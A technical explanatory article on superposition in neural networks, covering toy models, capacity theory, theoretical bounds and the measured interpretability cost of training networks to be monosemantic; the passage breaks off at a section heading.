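# The performance cost of suppressing superposition in trained neural networks

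## What does removing superposition mean, and how is its cost counted?

In superposition, a neural network layer represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions, by giving those properties overlapping representations. The overlap makes it hard to work out from a network's internal numbers how it arrives at an output, so researchers have trained networks with less overlap and measured how much capability they lose. This loss, together with any extra size or compute that a more interpretable model needs, is called the interpretability tax. Researchers disagree about how large it is and about whether making a model more interpretable lowers or raises its performance. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites one study in which less separation between meanings improved performance and another in which separation and capability rose together, and it calls the question unsettled.

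### Neurons, features and directions

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its own result back. Some layers move information between tokens, while the others, called MLP layers, contain the neurons. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a weight matrix to get one number per neuron, then applies an activation function to each number separately (the common ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero). A second weight matrix converts the results into a vector that is added to the stream. A neuron's activation is the number it holds on a given input.

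Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one thing. This makes a network harder to interpret than if every neuron were monosemantic, responding to one thing only. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Seeing this neuron activate therefore tells an observer little about what the model has recognised. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes an attempt to use GPT-4 to explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Short explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of them.

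A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in German". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in a layer's activation space. If feature *i* has the value *f*ᵢ and the direction *w*ᵢ, the layer's activation vector is the sum of all the products *f*ᵢ*w*ᵢ. A direction can run along the axis of a single neuron, which makes that neuron a clean detector for the feature, or diagonally across many neurons.

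There is some reason to expect the first arrangement in an MLP layer, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special. The residual stream has no special axes. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains that one could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in the neighbouring weights, and get the same output. Monosemantic neurons are therefore a goal for MLP layers, though superposition can also occur in the residual stream.

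### Superposition is not the same as polysemanticity

A space of *m* dimensions holds at most *m* directions at right angles to one another. A layer that represents more features than that has to let some directions overlap, and overlap has a price. Suppose all directions have length one and a later layer reads feature *i* by projecting the activation vector onto *w*ᵢ. It obtains

*f*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ) *f*ⱼ

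The first term is the feature's true value. The sum is interference, the error caused by other active features whose directions overlap with this one's. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second condition to the definition it adopts, that some single decoder must be able to recover every feature to within a stated tolerance. Without that condition, a layer that had mixed its features beyond recovery would count as storing them.

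Superposition concerns the angles between feature directions, while polysemanticity concerns what individual neurons respond to. If an MLP layer holds more features than neurons, some neurons must carry several, so superposition implies polysemanticity. But polysemanticity can occur without superposition, as Shi and colleagues show with two features and two neurons. Each feature starts with its own neuron, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. The first neuron now carries (*f*₁ − *f*₂)/√2 and the second (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. The two directions are still at right angles, however, so the features don't interfere, and reversing the rotation recovers them both.

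Training can produce mixtures of this harmless kind. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes a small network that learns to multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*. A natural solution uses the identity *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4, so the neurons respond to sums and differences of the inputs and none responds to *x* alone, even though the network has more than enough room for the problem's two dimensions. The essay also lists correlated features that end up on one neuron, training runs that settle on a good but untidy solution, and features that do not correspond to directions. According to the essay, superposition probably still accounts for a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real models.

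Neurons can also remain polysemantic after superposition is removed. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still had several meanings. A neuron that fires for several features and predicts each one vaguely can lower the loss more than a neuron that represents only one. An experiment that produces cleaner neurons may therefore have removed superposition, or it may have just corrected a misalignment between features and neurons. Only removing superposition involves giving up storage.

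### Ways of training against sharing

Researchers discourage sharing during training by several routes:

- Some change the activation function. Elhage and colleagues used one, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, in which large activations suppress small ones, so that a feature spread over many neurons fades.
- Others enforce activation sparsity, the condition that only a few neurons of a layer are active on any one input. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this with TopK, a rule that keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. (Feature sparsity is a different matter: it describes how rarely a feature occurs in the data, which no training rule changes.)
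- A penalty term adds to the training loss some quantity that rises as neurons take on more meanings. A coefficient sets how much accuracy the training will trade for a lower penalty.
- Sparse weights cut the connections instead of the activations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, zeroed all but the largest weights after every training step, down to about one nonzero weight in a thousand, so that each neuron could read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream.
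- An inserted concept layer is an extra layer whose units stand for separate concepts, and the network has to pass information through it.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the term interpretability-by-design for architectures and components that make features easier to access from the start. These methods all change the model itself. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a finished model's activations as a sparse sum of many features, without changing the model or its performance.

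### Four currencies of cost

The most direct measure of the performance cost is the difference in loss between an ordinary model and a modified one with the same number of parameters, trained on the same data. Loss is the error that training minimises. For a language model, it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, measured in nats. A probability of 37 per cent gives a loss of about one nat.

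A gap of a few hundredths of a nat means little to most readers, so some researchers instead report the size of the ordinary model that would perform equally well. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose ordinary models with one and two billion parameters reach losses of 2.3 and 2.1. A modified model with one billion parameters that also reaches 2.1 performs like an ordinary model twice its size. By the same measure, a modified model with two billion parameters that only reaches 2.3 performs like an ordinary model half its size.

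The conversion depends on a formula for how loss falls with size. A well-known one comes from the 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues that produced the Chinchilla language model. For a fixed amount of training data its size-dependent part is

L = E + A/N^0.34

where N is the number of parameters and E is a floor that no increase in size removes. The published constants are E = 1.69 and A = 406.4. At one billion parameters N^0.34 is about 1,148, so the second term is 0.354. For a model half the size it is 0.448, and for one 30 per cent smaller it is 0.400. The floor cancels in the subtraction. Performing like a model half the size therefore means about 0.09 nats more loss, and performing like one 30 per cent smaller means about 0.05.

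These figures are only an illustration. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found that the optimiser used for the original fit had stopped too early. Their own fit to reconstructed data gives A = 482.01 and an exponent of 0.3478. These values barely change the two gaps (0.097 and 0.047 nats), but a different architecture or dataset would need its own constants. The method is still widely used, according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the difficulties of estimating such laws.

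The same formula shows how the first two measures can diverge. At 50 billion parameters, performing like a model half the size raises the loss by only 0.025 nats. If a method always halved a model's effective size, the loss gap would shrink nearly fourfold between one billion and 50 billion parameters, and someone who looked only at nats would conclude that the problem was going away.

A third measure is how much more compute, or how many more neurons, the modified model needs to reach the ordinary model's loss. The result depends heavily on which ordinary model is used for comparison. Korznikov and colleagues compared their main sparse model with two. The first had the same loss with an eighth of the neurons, so the sparse model needed eight times the width to match it. The second had as many neurons as the sparse model and a lower loss in nats, since loss in their experiments fell as more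 neurons were active.

Gao and colleagues define capability as pretraining loss and compare sparse-weight and dense models at similar loss, so the models are about equally capable by that measure. But they also call their sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy", which a count of nonzero parameters would not reflect, and think them unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

Image classifiers are usually judged by task accuracy, the share of test questions or images a model gets right. Accuracy is also a useful check on language models, because loss averages over all tokens and barely changes when a model is weak in one narrow skill. In the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, the losses of ordinary and modified models mostly differed by no more than about 0.01 nats, but the modified models seemed better at arithmetic and the ordinary ones at TriviaQA, a test of factual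 recall. On most of the other tasks the models differed little, with no trend favoring either kind.

### How researchers score monosemanticity

A performance loss can only be judged against what was gained in return, which is harder to measure. The oldest method is to have people judge whether individual neurons are interpretable. Elhage and colleagues showed evaluators about 20 text snippets on which a neuron fired strongly and gave them one or two minutes to judge it. A neuron passed if a single rule or category, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest firings. The evaluators were some of the paper's authors, but they did not know which model a neuron came from. Their standards still differed. One evaluator passed about 20 per cent of the ordinary model's neurons, while two others passed about 40 per cent, apparently because the first was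 less willing to ignore small activations.

Automated explanation tests replace the evaluator with a language model. In Korznikov and colleagues' version, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describes a neuron from the texts that activate it most. Using only that description, it then sorts 20 new examples, ten on which the neuron is active and ten on which it is inactive. The score is the average accuracy over 100 neurons, and guessing would give 0.5. The sparse model scored 0.866, against 0.605 for the ordinary model with equal loss and 0.667 for the one with equal width. The test is inexpensive and repeatable, but it favours strong activations in two ways, because the description comes from the strongest examples and the active test cases are sampled in proportion to activation strength.

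That lean matters because a neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one sees only the top examples. They divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and scored samples from all of them. The median neuron of their small transformer scored zero, meaning the annotator could not form a hypothesis about it. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, saw the same effect in Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model. They compared its neurons with the features of a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates an MLP layer. The neurons scored about as well as the features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on samples from the whole range.

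Looking only at a neuron's highest values can also mislead. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a neuron whose highest pre-activation values fall on speech verbs such as "announced" and "whispered". Its lowest values are nearly twice as large in magnitude and fall mostly on "is" and "are", which a list of top examples would leave out.

This weakness is worse than ordinary measurement error in experiments that train against sharing, because a method can raise a score built on top examples by making a neuron respond more strongly to one meaning and more weakly to the others, even if the network still uses the others. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying that this problem had made them more pessimistic about the measure, which they said was probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models.

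Some researchers count how many units it takes to reproduce a behaviour, rather than examining single neurons. Gao and colleagues found that circuits for simple Python tasks were about 16 times smaller in their sparse models than in dense models of similar loss. But ordinary networks can also look good by this measure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models, without retraining, give as sparse a basis for tracing behaviour as sparse autoencoder features do.

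## Why would a network gain by letting features share neurons?

A layer with more features to represent than dimensions must either leave some out or let them interfere with each other. The argument for superposition is that interference does less harm than leaving features out when features are rare, because rare features seldom appear together. If so, superposition is a form of compression, and a network trained without it would have to be larger or perform worse. The argument applies both to storing features and to computing with them.

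### A small model of storage

Elhage and colleagues tested the storage argument on a network that compresses a list of feature values and then tries to restore it. The input *x* holds the values of *n* features. A matrix *W* turns it into a vector with only *m* dimensions, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and the transpose of the same matrix turns that vector back into *n* outputs:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

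Column *i* of *W* is the direction *w*ᵢ that represents feature *i*, and the bias *b* adds a constant to each output. Each feature is absent (zero) with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely. Training minimises the average of

*L* = Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

where the importance *I*ᵢ sets how much an error on feature *i* counts. Because the data are artificial, the researchers know exactly what the features are and can choose how rare and how important to make them. Nobody has that knowledge for a language model.

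In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all features were always present, the network gave the five most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other 15. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them in overlapping directions. Sharing began among the less important features and gradually reached the most important. Features first shared dimensions in pairs, with the two features pointing in opposite directions along one line. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, pairs persisted over a wide range of rarity, and the network used about half a dimension for each feature it represented.

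None of this happens without the ReLU. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and equally important, each has variance σ², and the bias takes care of the averages. The expected loss of the purely linear network is then

σ² [ Σᵢ (1 − |*w*ᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)² ]

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length, and the second grows as their directions overlap. Since *W*ᵀ*W* has rank at most *m*, the bracket cannot fall below *n* − *m*. A network that gives *m* features their own dimensions and drops the rest reaches this minimum, so sharing neurons can at best match it. Making features rarer does not change this, because rarity affects only σ², which scales the loss of every arrangement equally.

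### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two equally important features and one dimension, shows what the ReLU changes. Each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the other, and when present, its value is uniform between 0 and 1.

The network can keep one feature and drop the other, always predicting the dropped feature's average, *p*/2. Its loss is then the dropped feature's variance, which is the average square minus the squared average, or *p*/3 − *p*²/4.

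Alternatively, the network can store the two features in opposite directions, with *W* = [1, −1] and no bias. The stored number is *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). If only one feature is present, both outputs are exactly right, because the ReLU turns the negative number into zero. If both are present, the output for the larger one is too low by the value of the smaller one, and the output for the smaller one is zero, so both are wrong by the smaller value. The average square of the smaller of two uniform values is 1/6, there are two such errors, and both features are present with probability *p*², so the loss is *p*²/3.

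| Probability *p* that a feature is present | Loss with opposite directions | Loss with one feature dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 | 0.000033 | 0.0033 |

Sharing produces a lower loss than dropping a feature whenever *p* is below 4/7. The loss from dropping is roughly nine times as large at *p* = 0.1 and a hundred times as large at *p* = 0.01, because it falls in proportion to *p* while the loss from sharing falls with *p*².

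The break-even point also depends on the features' values and importance. Shi and colleagues work through the same case with features that are either 0 or 1. Two such features cancel completely when both are present, so sharing gives an expected loss of 2*p*². This is better than dropping a feature and predicting its average only if *p* is below 1/3. If the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance *I* (at most 1), the calculation with uniform values puts the break-even point at 4*I*/(2 + 5*I*). A feature one tenth as important as its partner should therefore share a dimension only if each is present less than 16 per cent of the time, because otherwise it does too much harm to the more important feature.

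Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size over a grid of feature rarities and importances. Each network ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored both features in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp and roughly where the formulas predicted. However, the formulas cover only a few natural arrangements. Tom McGrath found another, for networks without a bias, through an exact calculation published as a comment on the paper. When both features are common and important, their weights can point the same way, so the network stores something close to their sum.

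### How much overlap is unavoidable

Opposite directions overlap completely, which is the only way to fit two features into one dimension. In a wider layer, features can share at a much lower price. For *n* directions of length one in *m* dimensions, the largest overlap between any two (the absolute value of their dot product) is at least

√((*n* − *m*) / (*m*(*n* − 1)))

This is the Welch–Rankin bound, which can be proved from the table of all dot products, *W*ᵀ*W*. The table has *n* ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to *n*. At most *m* of them are nonzero, so the sum of their squares is at least *n*²/*m*. That sum equals the sum of all squared entries in the table. Subtracting the diagonal's contribution of *n* leaves at least *n*(*n* − *m*)/*m* across the *n*(*n* − 1) off-diagonal entries, so the largest squared overlap is at least the average, (*n* − *m*)/(*m*(*n* − 1)).

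With three directions in a plane, the largest overlap between any two must be at least 1/2. With 5,120 features in 512 dimensions, this lower bound is 0.042, and adding more features never raises it above 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of dimensions (0.044 here). A real layer may have larger overlaps, because only highly regular arrangements, in which every pair overlaps equally, meet the bound exactly (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*). If a network can tolerate a small fixed overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

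Small overlaps can still add up. If 100 features of size one are active and each overlaps with a given direction by 0.042, with random signs, the typical interference is about 0.42, nearly half the size of a real signal. The number of features active at once therefore limits sharing in a wide layer more than the total number of features does.

The nonlinearity removes part of this interference. If three features lie in a plane at angles of 120 degrees, each pair has a dot product of −1/2. When one feature is active with value *t*, the readouts are *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2, and the ReLU restores the input exactly by setting the negative readouts to zero. When two are active with value 1, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU gives the right features at half their strength. When all three are active with equal value, their directions cancel and the result is the same as if none were active.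 In an example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues, the three directions stand for red, green and blue, and a dark red and a medium salmon end up at the same point, so no decoder can tell them apart. Colours that use at most two of the three features all have distinct points.

The ReLU alone doesn't remove false signals from positive overlaps, because it lets positive numbers through. A slightly negative bias pushes the small ones below zero, where the ReLU removes them, but it also weakens the true signals. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, longer feature vectors made up for this weakening.

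Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove theorems about how far this method can go when features are either on or off. If features switch on at random and the directions are well spread, ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*) correctly identifies all the active ones, with high probability, as long as their expected number is no more than about *m*/log *n*. If the method must work for every possible combination of active features, the limit drops to about √*m*. In a layer with *m* = 512 dimensions and *n* = 5,120 features, ignoring constant factors, these limits are about 60 and 23 active features. The first limit is higher because the worst combinations are unlikely when features are independent. Real features are often correlated, so that limit may be too high in practice.

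### How a network divides its capacity

A trained network has to decide which features get a dimension, which share and which it ignores. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as the division of a fixed budget. They define the capacity of feature *i* as

*C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ·*w*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ·*w*ⱼ)²

where the sum includes *i* itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, 2/3 for each corner of the triangle above, and 0 for a feature that the network ignores. All capacities together cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

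When the loss is as low as it can be, a little extra capacity would reduce it by the same amount for every feature that shares neurons. Otherwise, moving capacity from one of these features to another would lower the loss further. A feature gets a dimension to itself if, even with a full dimension, its marginal reduction in loss is still greater than this shared amount. If even the first bit of capacity would reduce the loss by less, the feature gets none.

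The authors solve the problem exactly for a network whose neurons square their inputs. Its task is to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σᵢ *v*ᵢ*x*ᵢ², with fewer neurons than features, and the weight *v*ᵢ serves as the importance of feature *i*. The solution depends on the features' kurtosis κ, which is the average fourth power of a feature's value after scaling it to mean zero and variance one. Kurtosis is high when a feature is usually absent and occasionally large. If κ is above 3, the rule is:

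- a feature gets its own dimension if *v*ᵢ is greater than λ;
- it gets nothing if *v*ᵢ is less than 2λ/(κ − 1);
- it shares if *v*ᵢ lies in between.

The threshold λ depends on how many neurons are available. At κ = 3 the two limits coincide and the range for sharing disappears. Below that value, each feature again gets a full dimension or nothing. For a feature that is present with probability *p* and, when present, uniformly distributed on an interval centred on zero, κ is 9/(5*p*), so sharing helps only when *p* is below 0.6. At *p* = 0.1, features share if their importance lies between 0.12λ and λ. At *p* = 0.01, the lower limit falls to 0.011λ, so features of much lower importance get some capacity.

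This account suggests that a ban on sharing would force every feature's capacity to 0 or 1. The most important features already have a dimension each and would lose nothing. Most of the damage would fall on the middle group, where a few features would get a dimension of their own and the rest would disappear. A network could therefore lose much rarely needed knowledge while its average loss rose only modestly.

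Networks can also get the same gain by sharing neurons in different ways. In the squaring network, all the features that share neurons form one large group, so each neuron mixes many of them. In the ReLU networks of Elhage and colleagues, features often form small groups that do not interfere with one another. Scherlis and colleagues point out that small groups are easier to interpret, because one can choose axes so that each neuron mixes only a few features.

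### Computing with shared neurons

An MLP layer both stores features and combines them into new ones, and interference in its inputs could spoil the results. To examine this, Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 input features. Without sharing, this takes two neurons per feature, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Each neuron served a single feature when features were common, but when they were sufficiently rare, the network handled more features than it had neurons.

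Such networks sometimes use a pair of neurons to limit interference between features. The first neuron weights feature A by 2 and feature B by −1/2, and its output weights are the reciprocals, 1/2 for A and 2 for B. When B alone is active at −1, the neuron's activation is 0.5, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only 0.25 to A's. When A alone is active at 1, the activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but an erroneous 4 to B's. The second neuron pushes B's output below zero, where a final ReLU removes the error. The computation still works despite the interference, but correcting the errors uses part of the network's capacity.

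*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) examines how far such savings can go in principle. The task is to detect, for every pair among *n* on-or-off features, whether both are present (their logical AND). A network without sharing can use one neuron per pair, ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), and so needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 neurons, or 499,500 for 1,000 features.

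Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and gives it a bias of −1, so that it activates only if at least two features in its subset are present. Averaging all the neurons connected to both features in a pair shows whether that pair is present. Other active features also activate some of these neurons, but if few features are active at a time, these false activations are rare and the averaging dilutes them. The number of neurons needed then grows only as (log *n*)⁸/ε², where ε is the largest error allowed. If the inputs arrive in superposition, it grows roughly as √*n*/ε².

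These results apply to very large *n*, and the saving can vanish at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that (log₂ *n*)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. Allowing an error of 0.1 multiplies this by 100, to 2.5 trillion neurons, whereas using one neuron per pair requires only about 500 billion. The comparison ignores constant factors, which the theory doesn't specify, but the formula alone gives no reason to expect a saving in networks that anyone trains today.

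Errors can also build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with layers that reduce these errors. A network built this way can imitate a logical circuit *n* gates wide using roughly *n*^(2/3)*s*² neurons per layer, where *s* is the largest number of features active at any stage. The network needs twice as many layers as the circuit and fails on a negligible fraction of inputs.

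### A limit on what sharing can save

In the all-pairs task the network computes every combination, but a trained network needs particular combinations, and its parameters have to specify which ones. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a lower and an upper bound for this harder problem, in which the parameters must be able to specify any ordered list of *q* pairs.

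The lower bound comes from a counting argument. If one architecture can compute many different functions depending on its parameters, the parameters must contain enough bits to distinguish those functions. Reordering the *q* outputs alone gives *q*! different functions, so the parameters need on the order of *q* log *q* bits. This bound still holds, up to a constant factor, if the network makes mistakes on some inputs. A layer *m* neurons wide has about *m*² weights, so with a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight, the network needs at least about √(*q* log *q*) neurons. The upper bound comes from an explicit construction with about √*q* · log *q* neurons, which makes no errors when at most two inputs are active.

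Again ignoring constant factors, computing a million outputs requires at least about 4,500 neurons, and the construction uses about 20,000. A network with one neuron per output needs a million. However, a layer of *m* neurons can compute at most about *m*²/log *m* rare features, whereas the number it can store grows exponentially with *m*.

This limit is consistent with the smaller widths of Hänni and colleagues because the two results concern different tasks. In the all-pairs task the set of outputs is always the same, so the parameters don't need to encode which outputs to compute. Shi and colleagues make the same point and add that the lower bound applies to an architecture that must handle the whole family of lists, while a network built for one specific list may need less.

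The construction also quickly becomes less useful as more features become active. For *v* active inputs, its size grows by a factor of about *v*·2^*v* · log *n*. With ten active inputs, this factor is over 10,000 even without the logarithm, which eliminates the saving at a million outputs. A better construction might exist, but Adler and Shavit list the exponential growth as a limitation of their work.

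The bound on parameter bits holds with or without superposition, so sharing neurons reduces how many are needed but not how much information the weights must hold. Suppose a network computes a million ANDs, each taking two of a million inputs. With one neuron per output, the network can be described by listing each neuron's two inputs at about 20 bits apiece, or 40 million bits in all. By the counting argument, an arbitrary list of this kind can't be described in much less than 39 million bits, so the monosemantic network's description is close to the shortest possible. The network is wasteful only if its nearly empty weight matrix has to be stored and multiplied in full, as it is on standard hardware and software.

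### Does training find these solutions?

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not reach them. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already lets one read out the AND of every pair of inputs, so useful starting points for training are not rare. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques, which routes the two inputs of an AND to the same group of neurons, in small networks trained in the ordinary way. But trained networks may stay far from the theoretical bounds. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trains a toy model on the all-pairs task, restricting only the number of neurons and leaving parameters plentiful, and the model does not approach those bounds.

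Other experiments support the argument less. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a 50-neuron network that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rare features. Braun and colleagues found that the network reached a lower loss than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features into one another's targets, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

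Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the corrected task. With squared error, it handled half of the features and ignored the rest, just as a network without sharing would. When they raised the errors to a higher power, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, the network began to share neurons. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron handled ten to twelve features. Whether sharing helps therefore depends on the loss function as well as on how rare the features are. The task matters too, since the absolute-value network did share under squared error. Language models are trained with a different loss, which penalizes assigning low probability to the actual next token, and these experiments don't show whether that loss favors sharing.

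### Counting effective features in a trained network

Applying the compression argument to a real network requires knowing how many features the network represents. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate this number and defines superposition as compression beyond the point where a layer can hold its features without interference.

They first train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations. For each feature it finds, they add up its activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives a share *p*ᵢ. From the shares they calculate the entropy *H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ and the number of effective features, *F* = *e*^*H*. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives ψ, the degree of superposition. For example, if a layer has two neurons and four features with equal shares, *F* is 4 and ψ is 2. If one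 feature has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, *F* is about 2.6 and ψ is about 1.3.

In toy models, where the true amount of superposition is known, the measure ψ correlated with it at 0.94. In small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks, ψ did not rise above 1, even after the networks were compressed. The paper suggests that the inputs of these tasks are not sparse enough, which fits the theory. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, superposition was greatest in the early MLP layers and then declined. Dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons, reduced superposition.

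Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand deliberately misleading inputs. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such inputs as superposition formed, which suggests that robust networks should contain less superposition. Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced the number of effective features when the task was hard or the network was small, but could increase it when the task was easy and the network had ample capacity.

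A value of ψ below 1 does not prove that a layer has no superposition. The entropy used in the measure describes how evenly activation is distributed, and it gives the least weight to rare features, which are the ones the compression argument is about. Suppose one feature accounts for 90 per cent of all activation and 1,000 rare ones share the remaining 10 per cent equally. The formula counts these 1,001 features as 2.8, but a layer needs 1,001 dimensions to give each of them its own direction without overlap, however rare they are.

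### Which premises rest on measurement?

The toy models and theorems show that sharing neurons can benefit a network under certain conditions, but not that large networks meet those conditions. Researchers disagree about how well established the conditions are.

The most important premise is that features are rare. The toy experiments set rarity by hand, and the theorems assume that few features are active at once. Adler and Shavit call feature sparsity an empirical reality in large models. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of features are sparse, and suggest that networks may partly rely on dense ones. Elhage and colleagues give a plausible example of rare features. Language models can give facts about people of modest fame, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably turn up in fewer than one in a million tokens. Much factual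 knowledge is almost certainly like this. But much of the direct evidence for sparsity comes from sparse autoencoders, whose training rewards descriptions in which few features are active, so finding sparse features with them is weak evidence that the network's own features are sparse.

A second premise is that there are more useful features than neurons. Adler and Shavit cite researchers who extracted about twelve million interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, and thought the true number was probably orders of magnitude larger. But researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder in advance, which partly determines how many features it finds. The network also may not use everything that can be read from its activations. For example, the random layers of Hänni and colleagues contain the AND of every pair of inputs, but no later layer depends on any of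 them. The premise is probably true of models that store a vast number of facts, but nobody has an independent count of their useful features.

The third condition is that the network can tolerate interference between features. This is well established for toy models, where one can calculate the interference exactly. For real models the evidence is indirect. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to GPT-2's activations hardly affected its output, as one would expect if the network corrected small errors. They call this weak evidence. Polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence either, since they can also form when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

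The argument also assumes that neurons are the scarce resource, which Elhage and colleagues themselves question. They think superposition probably makes a network with a fixed number of neurons perform like a much larger one, and that removing it would greatly reduce performance. But they regard computation as the more fundamental limit, and in standard architectures every neuron uses the same amount of computation whether or not it is active. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception because they run only some blocks of neurons for each token. If a network used computation only for its active neurons, one could split a polysemantic neuron into several monosemantic ones without extra computation, except on inputs where the features would have interfered anyway. Their preliminary calculations suggest that superposition is not the best arrangement under this condition, though it becomes as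 good as dedicated dimensions in the limit.

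## Can small artificial networks be made monosemantic without raising the loss?

If features share neurons because a network has too few neurons, they should not need to share in a network with neurons to spare. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested this on small networks with artificial data and found that networks with practically the same loss could differ greatly in how many of their neurons were monosemantic, depending on how training began. But most of their networks had more neurons than features, and only a few features were active at a time. When a network has fewer neurons than features, preventing sharing can raise the loss considerably.

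### A task with known features

Each input began as a list *f* of 512 feature values. A feature was present with probability 1/64, so about eight were active at once, and its value was then a random number between 0 and 1. A fixed random matrix *P* compressed the list to 64 numbers, which were all that the network received. In the main task, the feature decoder, the network had to restore the 512 original values. Its output was

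*y* = *L*₂ ReLU(*L*₁*Pf* + *b*)

and training adjusted the matrices *L*₁ and *L*₂ and the biases *b* to minimise the squared difference between *y* and *f*. Most of the networks had 1,024 neurons, or two for each feature.

In Elhage and colleagues' storage model, the network learns its own compression. Here the features are already in superposition in the 64 input numbers, and the neurons can separate them. Success therefore means monosemantic neurons in one layer, while its inputs stay as mixed as before.

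There were two other tasks. In one, the network had to predict a second random compression of the same features. In the other, features could be negative and the network had to output their absolute values.

To measure monosemanticity, Jermyn and colleagues switched on one feature at a time at full strength and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. If *h*ᵢ(*F*ⱼ) is the activation of neuron *i* when only feature *j* is on, the neuron's score is

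*r*ᵢ = maxⱼ *h*ᵢ(*F*ⱼ) / Σⱼ *h*ᵢ(*F*ⱼ)

where negative activations count as zero in the sum. A neuron that responds to a single feature scores 1. One that responds with 1 to its main feature and with 0.01 to each of ten others scores 0.91, well short of the 0.999 that the authors required before they called a neuron monosemantic.

This test is stricter than looking at a neuron's strongest examples because it covers every feature. But a perfect score doesn't rule out all interference, since a neuron with a negative bias may stay inactive for each of several unrelated features on its own and still fire when they occur together.

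### Same loss, different neurons

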